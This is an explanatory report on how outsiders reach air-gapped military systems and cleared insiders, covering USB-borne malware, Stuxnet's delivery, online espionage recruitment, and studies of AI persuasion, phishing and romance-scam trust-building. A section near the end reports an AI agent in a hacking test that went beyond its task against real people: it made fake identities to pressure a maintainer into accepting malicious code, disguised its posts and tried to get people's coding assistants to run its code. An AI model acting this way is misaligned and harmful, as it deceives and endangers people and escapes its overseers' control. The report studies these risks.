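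Once the code is running, the attacker can send it instructions or receive its findings only when somebody carries a drive across the air gap, which may take days or never happen. Agent.btz had the same problem. An intruder on an internet-connected network can look around, send back what he finds, and change his plan, but an attacker working across an air gap has to plan ahead and can correct a wrong guess only by sending another drive.

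About half of the malware families in ESET's survey could only send data out. They performed a fixed set of tasks, usually scouting the system and copying files, and their operators could not update them. The others could receive commands on a drive, but most supported only a few, such as copying files of a certain kind or running a program stored on the drive. This is enough for espionage, because a program can copy everything that matches a pattern and analysts can sort through it later. Sabotage is harder because the code must identify what to change.

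All 17 families in the survey were built for spying, including Stuxnet, the only well-documented sabotage tool in the group. The trade publication SecurityWeek noted that Stuxnet also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected. A second case of early sabotage surfaced in April 2026, when SecurityWeek reported on Fast16, a program older than Stuxnet that spread by itself and tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software.

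ESET's count covers only what researchers have found. Antivirus companies discover much of their malware through reports their products send back, and an air-gapped computer sends none. Several of the families had operated for years before anyone exposed them.

Newer cases follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) traced a series of attacks on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. GoldenJackal had also attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*, and was very probably after confidential information. One of its tools, GoldenDealer, runs on the isolated computer and starts any program that an infected drive carries. ESET found that GoldenDealer was "already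 running", so the user only had to plug the drive in. It is unknown how the tool first got there, according to The Register's *Moscow-adjacent GoldenJackal gang strikes air-gapped systems with custom malware* (2024). An insider could have installed it, or it could have come from an earlier drive or a disguised file.

In December 2025 the North Korean group APT37 began a campaign, Ruby Jumper, that also used removable drives to reach isolated systems. The cloud security company Aviatrix describes malware that could steal data from these systems and run commands on them. The drives relayed traffic in both directions, according to Briefly's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign*, so the operators could send new instructions, but they had to wait for somebody to carry the drive.

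### Stuxnet: what a person could supply

Stuxnet is the best-known case of code damaging equipment behind an air gap. It attacked the control systems of the centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and came to light in 2010 after spreading to computers around the world. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel made it, but it is much less certain how it entered the plant.

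The claim that a recruited engineer took Stuxnet into Natanz comes mainly from Huib Modderkolk, a reporter at the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, who first made it in 2019. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), an English version he wrote with an American journalist, reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had reportedly recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company.

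According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the Iranians grew suspicious of a first front company, but a second, which offered to install equipment, got the engineer into the plant several times. He collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt their code. Around September 2007 he entered with the code on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed the AIVD's part to de Volkskrant. The engineer either plugged in the drive himself or manipulated someone else at Natanz into doing it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*.

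In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different version after two years of further reporting. According to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the carrier in this version was Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. He worked in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the code had most probably entered in a water pump, not on a USB stick. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two years after the operation, so he cannot confirm the account.

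The new version was based on more interviews, including 19 with employees of the two Dutch intelligence services, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*. Specialists still found problems with it. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". He may have been objecting only to the wording, since a pump could arrive with electronics that hold code, but the published summaries don't make this clear.

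Both versions say that the AIVD recruited a technician who entered Natanz in 2007, but they disagree about who the carrier was and what he carried. They come from the same reporter and rely on sources outsiders cannot question. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008), published before Stuxnet was discovered, offers some independent support for a Dutch operation. It quotes a report in another newspaper, De Telegraaf, that the AIVD had run an operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry and had recently recalled an agent. The quoted passage doesn't mention computer code. The Dutch therefore probably had an agent in Iranian industry, but the claim that he delivered Stuxnet is unconfirmed.

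If the claim is true, the agent supplied entry to the plant and, according to the 2019 version, details of its control systems, both of which were hard to get from outside. The details mattered at least as much as the entry, because Stuxnet had to find the right equipment and attack it without guidance. If van Sabben was the carrier, it is less certain who collected those details.

Van Sabben did not need to understand the code to deliver it. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation or what Stuxnet was. If so, he was a recruited agent who was also deceived about what he was carrying. Unlike strangers sending messages, the intelligence service that used him had set up companies to give him a reason to be in the building, and about three years passed between the request to the AIVD and the delivery.

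Nobody at the plant could have supplied the payload. Its makers wanted the code to damage the centrifuges in ways that the operators would mistake for ordinary faults. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis estimating that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that spent on an attack that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. To develop it, the makers had to build a full working copy of a group of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges and run it with real uranium hexafluoride, the gas they enrich. This required a state's money and engineers, as well as nuclear material that few organisations can obtain.

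De Volkskrant put the cost of developing Stuxnet at one to two billion dollars, a figure that Michael Hayden, CIA director in 2007, had reportedly given to one of its sources. Veteran malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen told SecurityWeek they doubted it. The estimate of how the money was split is also one analyst's judgement. The need for specialist engineering doesn't depend on either number.

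One delivery may not have been enough. According to Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*, Raiu suggested that van Sabben carried Stuxnet 0.5, an early version that did less damage than its successors. The makers updated the code in 2009 and 2010, so if Raiu is right, much of the damage came from versions they finished after the 2007 visit.

Stuxnet was hard to build because its makers wanted to break particular machines without the Iranians realising they had been attacked. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, later attackers might not care about disguise and could avoid much of the expense. Someone who only wanted to disrupt a network could do it with far less, and agent.btz caused disruption without being designed to. An attacker who wanted to control what a military system does would, like Stuxnet's makers, have to know the equipment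 in detail and get the code right before it went in.

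## Have strangers online got cleared people to give up secrets?

Yes, this has happened in at least one well-documented case. In early 2022 David Slater, a civilian employee at US Strategic Command, passed information classified Secret about the war in Ukraine to someone on a dating site who claimed to be a woman living there. Suspected Chinese operatives have also paid Americans for reports through fake consulting firms, but it is unclear whether any reports contained classified material.

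Manning, Snowden and Teixeira began copying secrets before any outsider asked them to. Slater was responding to requests, so his case is better evidence of what a stranger can get a cleared person to do.

### David Slater

Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. His lawyer said he had served 39 years in active and reserve duty, according to Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025). In August 2021 he became an Air Force civilian at Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that oversees American nuclear weapons. Nieberg's *Retired lieutenant colonel pleads guilty in Ukrainian ‘honeypot’ spy case* (2025) reported that he had a Top Secret clearance and worked in the logistics directorate.

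After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Slater attended briefings on the war that were classified up to Top Secret and SCI. From then until April, he sent some of what he learned to the person on the dating site. According to the Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, the information was classified Secret and covered military targets and Russian capabilities. Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* reports that Air Force investigators found he had also revealed American officials' travel plans. The official accounts mention no copied files. Slater typed what he had heard in briefings into a chat, which no guard or filter on the classified network could have stopped.

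The other person made little effort to hide what they wanted. Around 7 March they asked whether Slater trusted American intelligence on where Russia's troops were. Around 18 March they asked whether NATO and President Biden had "a secret plan to help us". They called him "my secret informant love" and "my secret agent".

They could also check some of his answers against the news. In one message they told Slater that he had been the first to mention NATO members travelling by train, which the Ukrainian news announced only that evening. On 14 April they thanked him for telling them that two American officials were going to Kyiv. That same day, according to Courthouse News, Senator Steve Daines and a colleague from the House of Representatives became the first American officials to visit Ukraine since the invasion. Anyone reading Slater's messages would have known by then that he had real access.

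Slater had taken courses in handling classified information, counterintelligence, and what he could not share with foreigners. The US attorney in Nebraska said that Slater's years of military experience should have made him suspicious, but they didn't, even though the other person was calling him a secret agent. We can't tell much from one case about how most cleared people would respond, but this one shows that an unsubtle approach can succeed.

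FBI and Air Force investigators worked on the case together. Slater was arrested on 2 March 2024, almost two years after the messages ended, and the Justice Department didn't explain how investigators had found him. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and two counts of disclosing national defence information. He pleaded guilty to the conspiracy in July 2025, and they dropped the other two counts. The two sides had agreed on a sentencing range that started at 70 months, and the government recommended a sentence near the bottom (Fortune, 2025). On 8 October 2025 the judge gave him the minimum, with a $25,000 fine and a year of supervision after his release (AP, *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years*, 2025).

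### Who was behind the persona?

The public doesn't know who Slater's online contact was. Courthouse News reported that when Slater pleaded guilty, the authorities had not said whether the contact's claimed identity was real or whether the contact worked for a foreign intelligence service. The indictment identifies the person only as "Co-Conspirator 1". When officials announced the plea, one referred to "someone claiming to be a foreigner" and another to an "unknown online personality".

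Nieberg calls the affair a honeypot, the usual term for using romance or sex to get secrets. That is a reasonable guess, but prosecutors have not claimed this. The messages could also have come from a real woman in Ukraine who was frightened and wanted news of the war, a Ukrainian intelligence officer looking for more than Washington was sharing, or a Russian one trying to learn how much the Americans knew.

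Whether the woman was real affects what the case is evidence for. If the persona was false, a stranger used it to get Slater, who held a clearance, to commit a crime. If she was real, Slater told secrets to someone he had grown fond of, and the case is more about indiscretion than manipulation. Either way, he knew he was giving classified information to someone who had no right to it.

The case is relevant to AI because the relationship took place over chat messages and email, which a language model can write. Nothing published suggests that software wrote these messages, and ChatGPT did not come out until that November.

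### Dickson Yeo's job advertisements

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean former PhD student working for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting company in 2018 and advertised jobs to attract people with security clearances. According to NDTV, 90 per cent of the résumés he received came from US military and government employees with clearances. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, says he received hundreds of résumés from cleared professionals.

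The applicants gave him much of the information he needed to choose targets. Clearance holders routinely list their clearance when they apply for jobs because employers pay for it, and a résumé also gives the person's employer, field and past postings. Someone who has just applied for a job expects a stranger to write back and ask about their experience.

When Yeo pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, he admitted commissioning reports from Americans he had found online, telling them that the work was for clients in Asia. One was a civilian on the F-35B fighter programme who had confided in him about money troubles. Another was an Army officer at the Pentagon, who received at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo also spent part of 2019 in Washington making contacts in person. He flew back that November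 intending to ask the officer for classified information, and the authorities arrested him when he landed. He received a 14-month sentence.

Yeo's advertisements brought him people with access, and some of them wrote for him. He was arrested before he could ask the officer for secrets, which he planned to do in person.

Yeo was one of many people making such approaches. In 2017 Germany warned that Chinese operatives had used fake LinkedIn profiles to target thousands of officials and politicians, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online. Most of those Britons may never have replied.

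### The fake consulting firms

Max Lesser, an analyst at FDD, has done much of the public work on the firms that came after Yeo's. In March 2025 he identified four consultancies and recruitment companies that were trying to recruit American officials who had just lost their jobs, according to The Japan Times (2025). Some of the firms shared websites or a server. That September, Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) reported that FDD had found a network of likely fraudulent sites dating back to 2021. In November 2025 Lesser published a list of more than 100 suspicious web domains.

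Late in 2025, a suspected front company wrote to a former senior State Department officer who had held a national security role, offering payment for an assessment of American policy priorities in Venezuela. The former officer described the approach anonymously in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) to warn others.

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security and counterintelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known together as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) attributes the activity to China's military intelligence services. There were thousands of adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, which calls the bulletin the first of its kind. The bulletin itself, Five Eyes' *Safeguarding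 Our Secrets*, sets out how a recruitment proceeds:

1. The recruiter posts an advert for a foreign policy or defence analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork, then ranks the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter conceals their identity and may ask about government contacts, or ask a member of the armed forces about their unit, base or ship.
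3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country.
4. The recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point, the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app.
5. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of someone they have never dealt with, and may hear that more sensitive material would earn more.

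The first report is work that retired officials often do legally. Each later request is only slightly more demanding than the last, and the recruit has already accepted money from the client. A recruit may know that a detail is confidential but still believe it is going to a consultancy in Singapore, which makes them both recruited and deceived in the terms used earlier.

The FBI seized 13 domains on 10 June, a week after the bulletin. According to the Justice Department, the operators began creating the websites in November 2023 and used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate. They paid through accounts in the names of fictitious people and used cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from.

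The FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement behind the seizure warrants, describes seven unnamed recruits. *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, by Lybrand for CNN, reports that the recruiters asked them for papers on subjects including Iran, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and relations between China and the United States, and pressed them for inside information. It is unclear whether any of the recruits handed over classified material. The FBI believes that the operators, all of them overseas, were working for the Chinese government "wittingly or unwittingly". The operators deny that any foreign government was involved. The affidavit had to show only probable cause, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

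Some of the work was careless. One of the websites carried testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, including the newsreader Ron Burgundy. An applicant who read the page closely might have noticed and left, but adverts cost little, and the operators needed only a few replies from people who didn't look closely.

The activity continued after the seizures. On 30 June Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was contacting Western analysts was a Chinese front. His question led researchers to a wider set of suspicious sites, which they described in FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026).

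CNN published its own investigation in November 2026, after interviewing a dozen people the suspected operatives had approached. Their targets included journalists and trade consultants as well as former officials, according to Yeni Şafak's *Suspected Chinese operatives used fake firms to target US officials*. CNN also analysed the code of the seized websites and found several more sites that imitated their style and content. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа*, a Bulgarian account of the investigation, most of Lesser's 100 or so domains had stayed online for months after he published them, though many had gone down more recently. Lesser called the 13 seized domains "just the tip of the iceberg". The FBI replied that some of its countermeasures might not be visible to the public, and the Chinese embassy rejected the allegations.

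Lesser's count is a rough guide to the scale of the effort. He linked the domains by shared features and hosting, which suggests common operators but doesn't identify them. One person can also register dozens of domains in an afternoon, so the number of sites is weak evidence of how many people were recruited.

Former officials told CNN that mass dismissals from the federal government had made the recruiters' job easier. People who had held clearances for years were suddenly looking for work, with little guidance on how to check a firm that wrote to them. However, people who have left government have usually lost their logins, so they can pass on what they remember but can no longer look up or change information.

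### What AI did and what people did

The Justice Department names only one specific use of AI in the 13-site operation, generating photographs. Lybrand, citing the FBI, adds videos. The photographs and videos showed employees who did not exist. Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, spoke more broadly of "AI-generated content" but did not say whether he meant text.

CNN's later investigation found that operators had used AI and stolen identities to build professional-looking websites with staff photographs and biographies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير*, an Arabic account of the investigation, doesn't separate what AI generated from what the operators stole. AI may well have written some of the profiles, but the FBI says the operators copied other text and photographs from the websites of real companies abroad.

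The Justice Department says human conspirators posted the jobs, chose topics of interest to Beijing, pressed candidates for inside information and arranged the payments. The Five Eyes bulletin describes intelligence officers and their affiliates posing as recruiters, and does not mention AI. In these cases, AI made it easier to look like a real company, but there is no public evidence that it persuaded anyone.

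Much of the recruiters' work was correspondence. The bulletin mentions interviews only "when they are required", which implies that some recruits never saw or heard a recruiter. Payment is harder to automate than correspondence because someone must open accounts in false names and get money into the United States, although cryptocurrency makes this easier.

### Sergeant Zhao

Jian Zhao, a US Army sergeant, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to transfer sensitive national defence information (Seck, 2026, *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*). He faces up to ten years in prison. The plea establishes only that he agreed with others to pass on the information, not whether he met the buyers online or who approached whom. His case shows that a serving soldier would sell secrets, but without evidence of how the contact began, we can't count him among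 the people China recruited online or tell whether a stranger's messages persuaded him.

### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

Intelligence officers commonly sort the motives for spying into money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Compromise means leverage, such as the threat to reveal an affair, a debt or an earlier crime. Ego covers the wish to feel important and resentment at not being treated that way.

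The consulting firms rely mainly on money. The payments are generous for a few pages of analysis, and a recruit who believes the consultancy is real doesn't notice how small they are for treason. The offer is also somewhat flattering to someone who has just lost a government job, because it suggests that a client abroad values their judgement.

Slater's case is mostly about ego, and partly about affection. The Justice Department mentions no payment. The other person praised his information, thanked him when it proved right and gave him a romantic role. Ideology may have contributed, since Slater could have told himself that he was helping a country under attack, but the court did not hear why he did it. Ideology is a clearer motive in the case of Laatsch, who offered secrets to a friendly government in protest at his own.

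Compromise does not appear in the public accounts of any of these cases, although Rozhavsky included coercion among the aims of the fake firms. An online stranger usually has nothing to threaten a person with until the first disclosure. Once Slater had sent his first classified message, whoever held it could have blackmailed him with the threat of a possible ten-year sentence. A recruit who has taken money for inside information is in a similar position.

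A stranger can exploit all four motives online by paying, flattering, arguing or keeping copies of messages. The scheme is much less useful for predicting who will give in, because debts, grievances and vanity are common among people who never betray anything, and investigators usually assign the motive after they have caught the spy. It also leaves out recruits who don't know that they are spying, and FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) describes the firms' targets as unwitting.

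### How many spies volunteer?

Two-thirds of the Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2007 volunteered, according to Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008). The other third were recruited, some by a friend or relative. Eighty per cent of the spies who started in that period received no payment. Herbig used a database of Americans involved in espionage kept by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security.

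A third is more than the 14 per cent of malicious insiders in Carnegie Mellon's collection whom outsiders had recruited or induced. The difference makes sense, because foreign governments employ people to recruit spies, while few outsiders try to recruit the employees of an ordinary company.

Herbig's figures cover only a few dozen people and end before recruiters started using professional networking sites on a large scale, so the share of recruits may have risen since. They also include only people who did spy, so they can't be used to estimate how often an approach works. That would require knowing how many cleared people were approached and how many of them gave something up. MI5's 20,000 is a partial figure for the first number in one country, and nobody has published a figure for the second.

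### From information to control

As with the famous leaks, the public record leaves out anyone who escaped notice, so strangers may have obtained more classified material than the prosecutions suggest. It also leaves out people who deleted a suspicious message, and they may be far more numerous. The evidence supports the claim that a stranger's messages can sometimes get secrets from a cleared person, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this works.

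Slater and the people who wrote for Yeo and the fake firms provided information. The official accounts of these cases don't describe a stranger asking anyone to load a program onto a classified machine, change a record or send an order. This doesn't show that the recruits would have refused, because the people running them wanted intelligence and had no reason to ask for anything else.

Strangers would probably still find it harder to get a cleared person to plug a drive into a military computer or alter its settings. The consulting firms succeed because a report for a client has an innocent explanation, which lets recruits avoid asking what they are really doing. A consultancy or a girlfriend abroad would have no comparable explanation for wanting someone to tamper with a military computer. A stranger could invent one, for instance by posing as technical support, but the cleared person could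 check that story with colleagues on site.

Finding someone with the right access is a separate obstacle. Slater worked at the headquarters that oversees the American nuclear arsenal, but in logistics, and he gave away information from briefings he had attended. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that he could have affected the command of a weapon. Anyone in the briefing room could have given an adversary information about the war, but an adversary who wanted control of a weapon would have to find one of the few people whose permissions include it.

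## How persuasive are AI systems, and would it work on cleared people?

AI systems now persuade strangers in text conversations better than skilled people do. In experiments, they have changed political opinions more than champion debaters did, drawn larger donations than professional fundraisers, and won more trust over a week of chat than trained human partners. A recruiter of spies would want this ability, but none of the experiments selected people for their security clearances or asked them to break the law, so they don't show that it would work in recruiting a spy.

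### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

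In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to that group.

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows each group's effect and the AI's lead over that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

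| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics; paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI to practise on | 9.7 | 4.1 |

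None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. The human persuaders were eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Canvassers may do better in person than when typing, but a stranger who approaches a cleared person online also has to type.

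Most of the AI's effect on opinion wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. By then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was the effect on donations. This may not matter to someone who wants a single click or document. It matters more when an insider has to keep cooperating for months, because a recruit who loses commitment can confess. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

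### Speed and volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write replies of roughly the debaters' length and wait roughly as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at noticing them. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied.

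A recruiter could make only limited use of this advantage. A long list of facts suits an argument about policy, but it would look odd coming from a girlfriend or a client, and David Slater's correspondent got secrets out of him with short, flattering messages. An AI writing in that style would lose much of its lead. If the result carries over from policy arguments, though, the AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. It may also have strengths besides facts. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although people who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything.

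### Targeted phishing

Spear phishing means writing an email to trick a specific person into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password. It needs less from its target than recruitment does, because the target only has to make a mistake, rather than decide to help someone.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written, personalized phishing emails on the staff of a university with 7,741 employees. Software searched the web for each person's email address, condensed the top results into a profile and wrote an email based on it. It used small, freely available language models running on the researchers' own hardware, and each email cost less than three US cents. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, with seven minutes for each, and other staff received generic phishing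 emails.

Ten per cent of the people sent a personalised AI email clicked the link, compared with about 4 per cent for the generic ones. The rate for handwritten emails was 24 per cent, though this figure is based on only 24 clicks. Staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker couldn't arrange.

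More information about a target didn't help the AI. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently in part because the models wrote in generalities when they had a lot of information. More capable models might not have this weakness.

In an older experiment, 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published these results in a journal in June 2026, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but they had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the models are from 2024. The experiment had 101 volunteers in four groups, or about 25 per group, and a few different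 clicks would have produced a gap between AI and the experts. Whether AI matches a skilled human at this is therefore unsettled. The financial benefit is much clearer. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), an AI wrote phishing emails based on targets' public social media posts, and participants found them less suspicious than real phishing emails. Participants were most suspicious of threats, romantic lures and offers of something in return. Slater's correspondent used romance, and the fake consulting firms offered something in return. Those approaches may work better on a dating site or a job board, where people expect to hear from strangers, than in an email.

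A phishing email can reach a cleared person's private accounts and unclassified work computer, which hold a lot of information about their debts, friends and habits. It can't cross an air gap by itself, but it can start a thumb-drive attack of the kind ESET catalogued.

### A week of conversation

In romance fraud, a swindler spends weeks or months winning someone's affection by text and then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build the trust.

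Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were both people. One was an AI running on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers programmed it to pause before answering, make small typing errors, keep notes on earlier days and revive conversations that had gone quiet. The other was a person with six hours of training in scam methods. Both partners kept the conversations platonic and followed a plan based on real scam manuals, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

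The AI got 46 per cent of the 22 volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18 per cent (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. Some briefly suspected they were talking to a machine but accepted its denials. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on.

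The gap between 46 and 18 per cent is less reliable than the finding that an AI could keep up the pretence for a week. The two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their normal work, without a scammer's experience or incentives. Another ten people dropped out before the end. Volunteers also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most people would ignore a stranger's message.

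Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in South-East Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Operators used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. Nobody reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage. The operations still used people for that because forced labour was cheaper. To get the victim's money, low-level workers handed over to senior staff, who could read hesitation and improvise. Dickson Yeo also waited for a meeting in person before he asked for secrets.

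Falling prices have probably weakened the economic reason for using people since then. The handover is a better sign of AI's limits in 2025, because the criminals with the most to gain from automated manipulation still didn't trust AI to make the most important request.

### The software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, tried to manipulate a real person without being told to. AISI had set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

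The most serious case involved Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where maintainers review changes from strangers and decide which to accept. It looked up the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code. One recipient suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

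This agent was trying to get a person to let code in, whereas the strangers who approached cleared people wanted information. It turned to social engineering after other routes had failed to solve the task, and it failed with someone whose job was to inspect code. AISI still concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

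The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though it also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI doesn't know how strongly the agent believed that the people were real rather than part of the test. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers would give in. Still, the incident is good evidence that a current model can think of manipulating a person to reach a technical goal, then plan and attempt it.

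### Imitating senior officials

An attacker who impersonates someone the target trusts can skip the weeks of trust-building. The FBI (2025) warned that since April 2025 people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials, or people they knew. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the target's personal accounts.

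In a December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI reported that the campaign went back to 2023 and that the impostors had posed as White House and Cabinet-level officials and members of Congress. They moved targets to encrypted messaging apps, where, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), they discussed current events, asked about American policy, proposed meetings with high-ranking officials, and requested personal documents or wire transfers.

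The FBI's warnings show that the impostors reached people close to power, but not how many complied. Some of the requests look like ordinary fraud. The questions about policy resemble those from the fake consulting firms and could have drawn out sensitive information. The FBI hasn't announced that anyone gave away secrets.

### A former case officer's argument

Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer, someone who recruits and handles secret sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) considers how AI will affect that work.

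A case officer has to persuade a target to meet, then to become a source, and then to keep supplying secrets. Mulligan writes that the best AI models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". He suggests that officers take advice from a model trained to be persuasive. Before a meeting, the officer would give it the target's social media posts, the agency's reports and some political background. The model would recommend what language to use, which topics to avoid, how to answer likely objections, what to wear and where to meet. It could also prompt the officer through an earpiece during the conversation.

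Mulligan bases his claim about persuasion on laboratory studies like those above, most of them older. He adds a practitioner's judgement that the ability would be useful in recruitment. His proposal keeps a human officer in the room, and he thinks human spying will become more valuable as AI spreads, partly because some secrets will be kept on air-gapped systems that technical collection cannot reach.

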